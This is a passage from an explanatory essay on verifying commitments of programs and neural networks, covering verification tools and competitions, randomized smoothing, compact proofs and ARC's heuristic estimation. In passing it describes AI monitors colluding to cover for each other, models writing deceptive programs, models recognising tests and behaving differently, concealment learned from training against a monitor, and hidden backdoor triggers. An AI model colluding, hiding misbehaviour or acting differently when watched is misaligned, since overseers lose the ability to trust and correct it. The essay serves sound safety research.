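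|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

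The exact figures matter little, because they depend on the choice of eight toy programs and on an assumption about how two of the undecided pairings turn out. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

The loss of DupocBot's guarantee matters more for commitments. A program that has only probabilities may cooperate with an opponent that defects, because the proofs it found were about other programs. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some kinds of partial information don't help. Suppose each owner can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the owner likes. If neither owner randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection, as in the ordinary game. Testing has the same weakness when a program can distinguish the tests from a real sale.

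Cooperation between programs isn't always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems meant to check one another, where cooperation would mean covering for each other.

### When the code is a neural network

In principle, DupocBot could read the weights of a neural network, since the network is also a program. But a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement has to identify the opponent. If it does so by listing ten billion weights, the proof needs more than ten billion symbols just to state its conclusion.

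Trained networks probably face a worse problem than length. Löb's argument starts from the fact that if a proof of cooperation exists, the program will find it and cooperate. In DupocBot, a single "if" statement shows this. A trained network has no such statement, so nobody can establish the argument's first step, even if the network tends to cooperate with partners it treats as trustworthy.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces proof with judgment by using language models as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's code. This handles code that is hard to prove things about, but it gives up DupocBot's protection against exploitation. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, whereas a language model may misinterpret the code and cooperate with a program that defects.

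Another approach is to have the network write an ordinary program that acts for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write Python programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game about collecting coins. They first tested whether models could read such programs by asking them to predict whether each of 239 existing strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Today's models are much stronger, but even a model with a better score would be predicting a program's behaviour, not proving it.

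The models that wrote programs for the games could also see their opponents' earlier code. Some had instructions to deceive when it helped them, and these sometimes wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't try to verify any of the programs formally, though short Python programs are much better suited to formal proof than the networks that wrote them. Such a proof would cover only the submitted program, and the model could write a different one for the next round.

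## Can a commitment be proved of a trained neural network?

When a network writes an ordinary program to act for it, people can try to prove things about that program. If the network chooses the actions itself, the proof has to be about its weights, which we assume are frozen after training.

In a single pass, each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the values to the next layer. The number of layers is fixed and there are no loops, so the halting problem doesn't arise, and in principle one could check every input. But a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such pictures. A proof therefore has to cover huge numbers of pictures at once, which can take a lot of computation. It also needs a formula for what the network must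 not do, and nobody has such a formula for many of the things people care about.

### A network with two units

The most common function in this work is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The commitment is that the output is at most 1.5. This holds because the output is the distance between a and b, which can't be more than 1. A verification tool has to prove the commitment from the weights.

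Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, finds a lower and an upper bound for the value at each step, much like the table for the eight-line program. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the method fails to prove that the sum stays within 1.5. The upper bound is too high because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which is impossible.

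Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If a ≥ b, the second unit is 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first unit is 0 and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the commitment holds.

A better kind of bound can sometimes avoid the split. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most

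(a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Interval bounds discard the fact that both units depend on the same a and b, but the formulas here retain it, so the variables cancel. Passing such formulas from layer to layer is called linear bound propagation.

Linear bounds can fail too. If the commitment is that the output never exceeds a + b, the bound can't prove it, because it allows an output of 1 when a and b are both 0. Splitting into cases can prove it. If a ≥ b, the output is a − b, which is at most a + b because b isn't negative, and the other case is similar. The best tools combine the two methods in an approach called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split on a unit if the bounds aren't good enough, compute new bounds for each case, and repeat this for any case that is still unresolved.

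### How hard the worst cases are

Each unit that a tool splits on can double the number of cases. ACAS Xu, a standard test problem, is a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually rule out nearly all of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

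There is probably no fast method for verifying every ReLU network. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. The puzzle is to make each of several variables true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where a typical clause is "p or not q or r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(q − p − r) is 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The inputs could also be fractions, so for each variable we add a term such as p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 if p is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

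Let the output be the sum of all these terms. It is 0 if the inputs solve the puzzle and positive otherwise. The network therefore keeps the commitment "the output is always above 0" exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network could also quickly solve every such puzzle, which is probably impossible.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, accept inputs of varying length, which can make verification harder still. Großmann reports a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about "unique hard attention" transformers, in which each position in a text draws on exactly one position at a time instead of a weighted mixture. Verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Mathematicians have proved that no fast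 method exists for EXPSPACE-complete problems, though they have not ruled one out for NP-complete problems.

Ordinary language models use weighted mixtures and limit the length of their input, so this theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment* that such limits also prevent undecidability.

Agarwal presents the limits on verification as a trilemma, in which a method can have any two of three properties but not all three. The método can be sound, complete (it never rejects a network that keeps the commitment) or tractable (its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network). Some tools are sound and complete for simple conditions but can take exponential time. Interval bounds are sound and tractable but not complete, since they rejected the two-unit network, which keeps its commitment. A program that approves every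 network is complete and tractable, but it is useless because it isn't sound.

For ReLU networks, NP-completeness rules out having all three, assuming NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Agarwal gives a second argument and says it would hold without that assumption. Suppose a system outputs 1 when its input is above some threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and is acceptable if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a finite set of tests can miss the difference. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't add a second obstacle to proof, because a verifier that can read the weights only has to look up θ and compare it with 0.05.

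The trilemma applies to methods that must work for every network, so designers can still choose a network that is easy to verify. Someone who receives a network from a stranger doesn't have that choice, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some networks can have hidden behaviours that nobody can feasibly detect, even with full access to the weights.

### What current tools can prove

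Worst cases are a poor guide to how well tools perform on the networks people train. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has measured that performance since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Within a time limit, a tool must either prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or find an input that violates it.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so AI can now write verification tools for networks as well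 as proofs about ordinary programs.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of how much splitting matters. It searches for violations and then tries linear bounds, but it never splits. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of its gap to the winner is because it attempted 17 sets of problems and the winner attempted 24. Still, finding violations seems to be much easier than proving that there are none.

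For a breakdown by type of network, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the previous year's figures. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on five sets of problems:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proofs | Violations | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
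| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers, smaller photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first verified these networks, problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

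The table also shows that size alone doesn't determine difficulty. VGG-16 is a huge network, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few cases to consider. The transformers are tiny, especially compared with language models, which have billions of weights, yet their problems were much harder. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that tools might be able to solve the problems, but also removed the easiest ones, so the 75 failures out of 200 may exaggerate the difficulty.

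For networks that label pictures, the usual condition is that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than some small amount, such as 1/255 of full brightness. A proof of this covers more pictures than anyone could test, but they are all nearly identical to one chosen picture. The next picture the network receives will almost certainly not be among them. A commitment in the sense used here has to cover every input that might arrive. The ACAS Xu conditions come closer, since they cover whole ranges of flight situations, but those networks take only five numbers as input.

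Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel, labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the test pictures that the label would stay correct under any such change. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these pictures correctly, so few companies would choose the easier-to-verify networks unless they badly needed the proof.

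### How far to trust the tools

A proof from one of these tools is weaker evidence than the proofs behind seL4 or xv6, because a small proof checker has checked those. The competition requires a tool that reports a violation to supply an input that anyone can try, but it doesn't require a tool that reports a proof to supply anything a second program could check. The organisers hope to require this eventually. In 2026, NeuralSAT, which had come second the year before, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck gave none.

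Rounding causes a different kind of error. Many tools treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round every result, and different machines can round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a condition on one machine and satisfied it on another. On the CIFAR-100 problems, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and came first. When the organisers instead accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

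Rounding matters less if the proof leaves a margin. If someone proves that the output of the two-unit network is at most 1, a rounding error of a millionth won't take it past 1.5. But many competition problems leave little margin, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs.

### Keeping a car on the road

One pass through the network produces one action, but a commitment usually concerns a whole run, in which each action changes the next input. In *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use a small example to show how a fact about one pass can support a theorem about every run.

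A network steers a car along a road in a crosswind. At each step, it receives the current and previous readings of a sensor that measures how far the car is from the centre line, and changes the car's sideways velocity. The edges of the road are 3 units from the centre. The theorem is that if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

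The proof uses only one fact about the network. If x is the current reading and y the previous one, and both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

This means the network's output is always within 1.25 of y − 2x. Two networks with completely different weights would do equally well if both satisfied this lemma.

The rest of the proof uses an invariant for the car. At each step, the car's new position is its old position plus its velocity plus the new wind speed. The sum of the car's current position, its velocity and the wind speed, called m, is where the car will be one step later if the wind stays the same. The invariant is that m lies between −2 and 2. This is true at the start if the car is at rest on the centre line and there is no wind.

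Suppose the invariant is true at some step. The wind can change by at most 1, so the next position lies between −3 and 3 and the car is still on the road. The next sensor reading is then between −3.25 and 3.25, so the lemma applies. The positions, the old velocity and the wind speed all cancel in the new value of m. This leaves the network's deviation from y − 2x, which is less than 1.25, and the sensor errors, which contribute at most 0.25 through y and 0.5 through 2x. These add up to less than 2, so the invariant is still true.

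People can prove this part in an ordinary proof assistant. That would be hopeless for the network itself, but a specialised tool such as Marabou can prove the lemma. Daggitt and colleagues call the mismatch between the two the embedding gap. The lemma is about positions on a road, but the network was trained on numbers between 0 and 1, so a reading of 3.25 must be converted to 0.90625. Their tool, Vehicle, makes such conversions automatically, splits the lemma into two queries for Marabou and passes the result to the proof assistant. It includes a fingerprint of the network so that nobody reuses the proof after the weights change.

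The theorem covers runs of any length, but someone had to know how to steer the car before writing the lemma. The formula y − 2x is already a good controller, so for a task this simple, one could use it instead of the network.

### Learned controllers in closed loops

For more complicated machines, people often don't have such a formula or an invariant. Tools can instead calculate forwards from a region that contains every starting state. They bound what the network might do anywhere in the region, find a new region that contains every state the machine could reach next, and repeat. Each new region usually includes some states that the machine can't reach, and these errors build up with every step.

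*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems of this kind. None of the controllers had more than about a thousand neurons. In one problem, a car with a learned cruise control must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front suddenly slows down. All four tools proved this in under four seconds, though one analysed a version in which the network reacts continuously instead of every tenth of a second.

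Another problem shows that a learned controller, like the escrow program, can be committed in one state and not in another. Nine small networks advise a pilot every second to climb, descend or carry on, and the pilot's aircraft must stay out of a danger zone around another aircraft for ten seconds. The pilot is assumed to always pick the permitted acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest together. Two tools proved that the pilot's aircraft stays out of the zone if it is initially descending at 19.5 feet per second, but both found a violation at 22.5 feet per second.

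The tools could not solve some of the other problems as stated. In one, a spacecraft approaching another must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The controller seems to manage this in simulations for the required 40 seconds, but no tool could prove it for the full range of starting states. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. In another problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart, making a decision 50 times a second. Only CORA succeeded, and only for a range of starting states 40% as wide in each dimension as the original.

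No proof for a full range of starting states covers more than 20 seconds of operation. The tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one of them, JuliaReach, has become much faster on several. Proofs about whole runs remain far less advanced than proofs about single passes through a network. Training can also make verification faster. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training accounted for uncertainty about the robot's state.

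### Writing the commitment down

The conditions in these problems are all statements about numbers, such as a distance, a speed or the score a network gives one label compared with another. Commitments about language are much harder to express in this form.

One set of problems in VNN-COMP deals with sentences, including questions from users who want to know whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They treated each list as a point and drew the smallest box around the points. The problem is to determine whether a small network gives the right label to every point in the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving that the network labels every point correctly in 433 boxes and finding a mislabeled point in each of the other 647.

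It isn't clear what either result means for users. Someone may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and a violation may be a point that matches no sentence. For the car, a simple change of scale closed the embedding gap. Here the conversion is a large network, and nobody has a formula for "has the same meaning". Even a perfect result would show only that the small network recognises the question, and the chatbot could still answer it dishonestly.

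A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose such a model handles payments for the escrow service. A programmer could write down today the condition "the output never contains the payment command unless the input contains a valid confirmation code", because it refers only to tokens. Whether the model deceives the buyer also depends on the facts, on what the model has reason to believe and on how the buyer will understand the message. The sentence "your parcel has left the warehouse" consists of the same tokens whether it is true or false, and if false, it may be an honest mistake. The designers of KQML had a similar problem with "believes".

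Großmann accepts that people can specify some narrow targets, either explicitly, such as a list of actions an agent may take, or through examples, such as examples of toxic language. Human values in general are a worse target for a proof because people disagree about them and change their minds.

Examples can partly take the place of a formula. One could use them to train a second network to detect deception, then try to prove that the model never writes anything the detector would flag. VNN-COMP already includes problems with this structure. One network draws a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the picture, and the condition to prove is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. In 2025, four tools each settled between 19 and 21 of the 21 problems. But if the second network misjudges distances, the vehicle can be in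 the wrong place even though the proof is correct. A proof that relies on a deception detector would have the same weakness, and Großmann warns that training a model against a monitor can encourage it to conceal its misbehaviour.

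## What weaker guarantees are available when a proof is out of reach?

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model handling payments will never release money early. People can still count how often it does so in tests, prove a narrower property, or estimate the probability of early release from the model's weights. Each method supports a different claim, and any of these claims is easily mistaken for a commitment.

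### Counting clean trials

Suppose the escrow service's model handles n test sales, drawn independently at random from a large collection, and never pays early. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. A model with a rate of 3/n or more would therefore pass the test at most e⁻³, or about 5%, of the time, which statisticians express as 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials at 95% confidence and about 6.9 million at 99.9%.

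This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the service will go on handling sales. At a rate of one in a million, the next three million sales would include about three early payments. If a tester starts with no idea of the rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean trials the next n have only about an even chance of all being clean.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test sales. Suppose the model pays early whenever the seller's message contains a certain string of twenty letters. Random tests will almost certainly never include the string, so the model passes, and the bound is correct because violations are rare among sales drawn that way. But a seller who knows the string can make the model pay early every time. Inputs can also change without an adversary. If the model misreads confirmations in Portuguese and the tests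 contained none, the bound does not apply to the sales the service handles when it opens in Brazil.

Tests are also less reliable if the model can recognise them. Paul Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware that people are evaluating them. If a model behaves differently in tests, testers can accurately estimate its failure rate there and still not know its failure rate in use.

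### Randomized smoothing

A guarantee against an adversary should cover every input in some region. Randomized smoothing provides such a guarantee for networks too large for the exact verification tools. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. For a network that labels pictures, it adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and uses the most common label in place of the network's single answer.

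The noise added to each number in the picture follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p, and p is more than half. Then the vote is also "cat" for every picture within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, R is about 1.16.

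To prove this, suppose the picture moves by a distance d, so that the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by d. In the worst case, all the network's other labels lie on the side the cloud moves towards, and the probability of "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This is still above 1/2 if d is less than R. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for a network of any size that can be run.

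Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they certified the correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the test pictures. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a second network to remove the noise before the first one labeled the picture. The two networks together have about 860 million parameters, over six times as many as VGG-16.

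A distance of 0.5 is small, however. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The certificate holds if an adversary changes one of them by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.0013. It also covers only the vote, not the original network used alone. Versions for text cover messages that differ in a few words or characters, but a dishonest seller can rewrite the whole message.

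### Short proofs from understanding a network

Someone who knows how a network works can sometimes prove things about it in fewer steps. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tests this approach on one-layer transformers that have learned to output the largest number in a short list. Four numbers, each from 0 to 63, can form about 16.8 million lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest possible proof.

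These networks give most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A shorter proof can establish how much more attention larger numbers get than smaller ones, then put an upper limit on the error that the remaining attention can cause. This requires checking thousands of pairs or hundreds of thousands of triples of numbers, instead of millions of whole lists.

Shorter proofs generally guarantee less accuracy. A model's weights never exactly match the explanation used in the proof, and the part left over looks like noise. A proof that doesn't examine this noise in detail must assume that all of it does as much harm as possible at once, and these allowances for error grow with each step of the calculation. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle.

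*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and compute the result of doing one after the other. The proof runs three times faster than trying every input, a modest saving because there are only 14,400 inputs. It guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand. It considers getting the explanation from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's internal activity using a limited set of features. AI's recent success at writing proofs should also help, but it won't remove the noise in the weights, which probably matters more in large networks because errors have more steps in which to grow.

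A compact proof is a real proof, with no confidence level attached, but it only bounds average accuracy. A guarantee of 95% accuracy on the 16.8 million lists allows more than 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify them. The bound would have to be above 99.99999% to rule out every error.

### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst-case allowances with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, is trying to do this in general using heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates the result of a calculation from its structure, and treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

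The two-unit network that outputs the distance between a and b is a simple example. If a and b are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then a − b follows a bell curve with variance 2, so the output exceeds 8 about 1.5 times in 100 million. Finding even a few such cases by testing would take hundreds of millions of runs. This calculation is exact, but in a deeper network the sums at each layer follow bell curves only roughly, so the same method gives an estimate instead of a theorem.

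*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from ARC, gives an example of how many fewer trials might be needed. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all true, and each is true once in a million cases. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent, though. If they always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

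ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an estimator's default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and it runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average output at 1. ARC's estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, treating the unchecked inputs as averaging 0, unless someone explains why they would also give 1. This caution makes sense for a trained network, because training may have made it behave well only on the kinds of inputs people check.

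ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a short explanation that lets such a method be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method must answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answers.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for one kind of network. An MLP is a plain layered network like those in the previous section, and here its weights are random rather than trained. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes each layer's means, correlations and some more complicated statistics from those of the layer before. These statistics describe which values a layer is likely to produce, whereas interval bounds describe only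 which values are possible.

In networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%, where sampling would usually have found no cases.

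### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have only begun to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, set the standard task, which is to estimate how often a particular token will be the model's first choice for the next token when the input is drawn at random from a known distribution. The models are transformers with one, two or four layers, and the probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. To find the true values, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution.

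One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the model produce a given token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. Another splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations. This method assumes the two parts are independent, which is not quite true.

Importance sampling had the lowest average error in the 2024 comparison, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, so its unadjusted estimate of their probability is zero. The recombination method's unadjusted estimates are usually too high, especially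 for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu add a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones, just as a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each. Its estimates are less biased but vary more, and a few are far too low. The best method therefore depends on which errors do more harm. A buyer worried about early payments should prefer overestimates to underestimates, but none of these methods guarantees that the true probability is below its estimate. The event is also much simpler than deception, since anyone can see which token the model chose.

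### Does every surprising regularity have an explanation?

ARC's approach assumes that if a network does something too regular to be chance, there is a reason in its structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics in general. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

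The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. A circuit is special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is about e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, we would expect 1,024 such outputs, so having none by luck is practically impossible.

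The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts each special circuit when given the right short explanation for it, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. It would mean, for example, that every unsolvable logic puzzle has a short proof that it is unsolvable. Requiring only 99% makes the conjecture more plausible, but it also means that the checking program isn't sound. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern has about a 37% chance of being special, and the program may have to accept it on that evidence even if it isn't special.

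*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) states a version of the conjecture for neural networks and takes no position on whether it is true. Even if it is, someone still has to find the explanations. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This doesn't help a buyer who receives only the finished weights.

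### Setbacks with trained networks

ARC's results on random networks haven't carried over to trained ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks that ARC offers as a challenge. Three of those it has studied find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | full understanding, and an estimate far more efficient than sampling |
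| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full understanding, and an estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial understanding, and no estimate that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions and checked each one. This doesn't work for the largest network because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In that network, they worked out what five of the 16 units do, but most of the others had too many connections to separate. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and language models are far larger, with billions of parameters.

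In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks explanations very likely exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He still considers the work worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking control from people, and because failure might become clear within a year.

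### From "never" to "rarely"

A clean test record and a tiny estimated probability of failure both allow exceptions, so neither amounts to a commitment. Smoothing comes closer because it covers every input in a region, but each region surrounds one known picture. A compact proof could establish a commitment if its bound ruled out every error, though for networks this small one could try every input instead.

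Many buyers can do without a commitment. If a sale is worth $100 and the model pays early once in a million sales, the expected loss is a hundredth of a cent per sale, so the service can afford to refund every affected buyer.

A refund does not help if a single violation is catastrophic. At a rate of one violation per million actions, a system that acts a million times has a 63% chance of at least one violation. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion actions, the rate must be no more than about one in 100 billion, and showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 billion trials without a violation. Heuristic arguments might one day show that a rate is this low without so many trials, but an error in their assumptions could cause them to miss a catastrophic violation.

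Proofs carry some risk too, since their assumptions may be false. But if they are true, no input can violate the proved commitment, so an adversary gains nothing by searching for one. If the violation rate is one in a million, a bad input probably exists, and an adversary has reason to look for it.

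## Does a proof survive further learning?

A proof about a program covers a set of states, and learning changes the state. A network may therefore break a commitment proved before further training, just as the eight-line program could break its promise once x had changed.

In principle, the usual proof methods also work for a system that keeps learning. A training procedure is also code, so we can treat the learning system as one fixed program that sometimes updates its own weights. To prove that it keeps a commitment in all its runs, updates included, we need an invariant that every update preserves, whatever data the update uses. Without one, the proof covers only the present weights, and someone has to redo it after each update.

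### Learning without changing the weights

The simplest way to keep a proof valid is to freeze the weights and, as with the steering network, store a fingerprint of them to detect any change.

A system with frozen weights can still learn. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that see each task only once and carry reusable experience from one task to the next without changing their weights. Other agents change the software around the model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, a programming agent that rewrites its own tools while it works.

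Suppose the escrow service's model keeps notes. After fifty smooth sales it writes "this seller always delivers, no need to wait for the courier", and the note becomes part of its input for the next sale. A proof that covers every possible input also covers every possible note, so this kind of learning can't invalidate it. But most proofs about neural networks cover only a small range of inputs, and inputs that include the notes may fall outside that range. If the model rewrites its tools, a proof about the old tools doesn't apply to the new ones.

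### Keeping the weights inside a proved set

A proof survives further training if it covers all the weights that training can reach. Suppose a tiny payment network computes the score wc − b, where c is 1 if a courier has confirmed delivery and 0 otherwise, and pays if the score is above 0. Without a confirmation the score is −b, whatever the value of w, so the network never pays early as long as b is at least 0. Training can therefore change both weights if the program sets b to 0 whenever an update would make it negative. "b is at least 0" is then an invariant, whatever the training data. This guarantees only that the network never pays early. The network is guaranteed to pay after a confirmation only if w also stays above b.

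In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues apply this idea to larger networks. They give each weight an interval around its current value and prove that every combination of weights within these intervals, which together form a box, meets the requirement. They use interval bounds as before, but with the input fixed and the weights varying. After each update, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end, so the proof holds whatever training method or data produced the update. Bounding the network's output over the box takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once, but finding a large box takes many such calculations.

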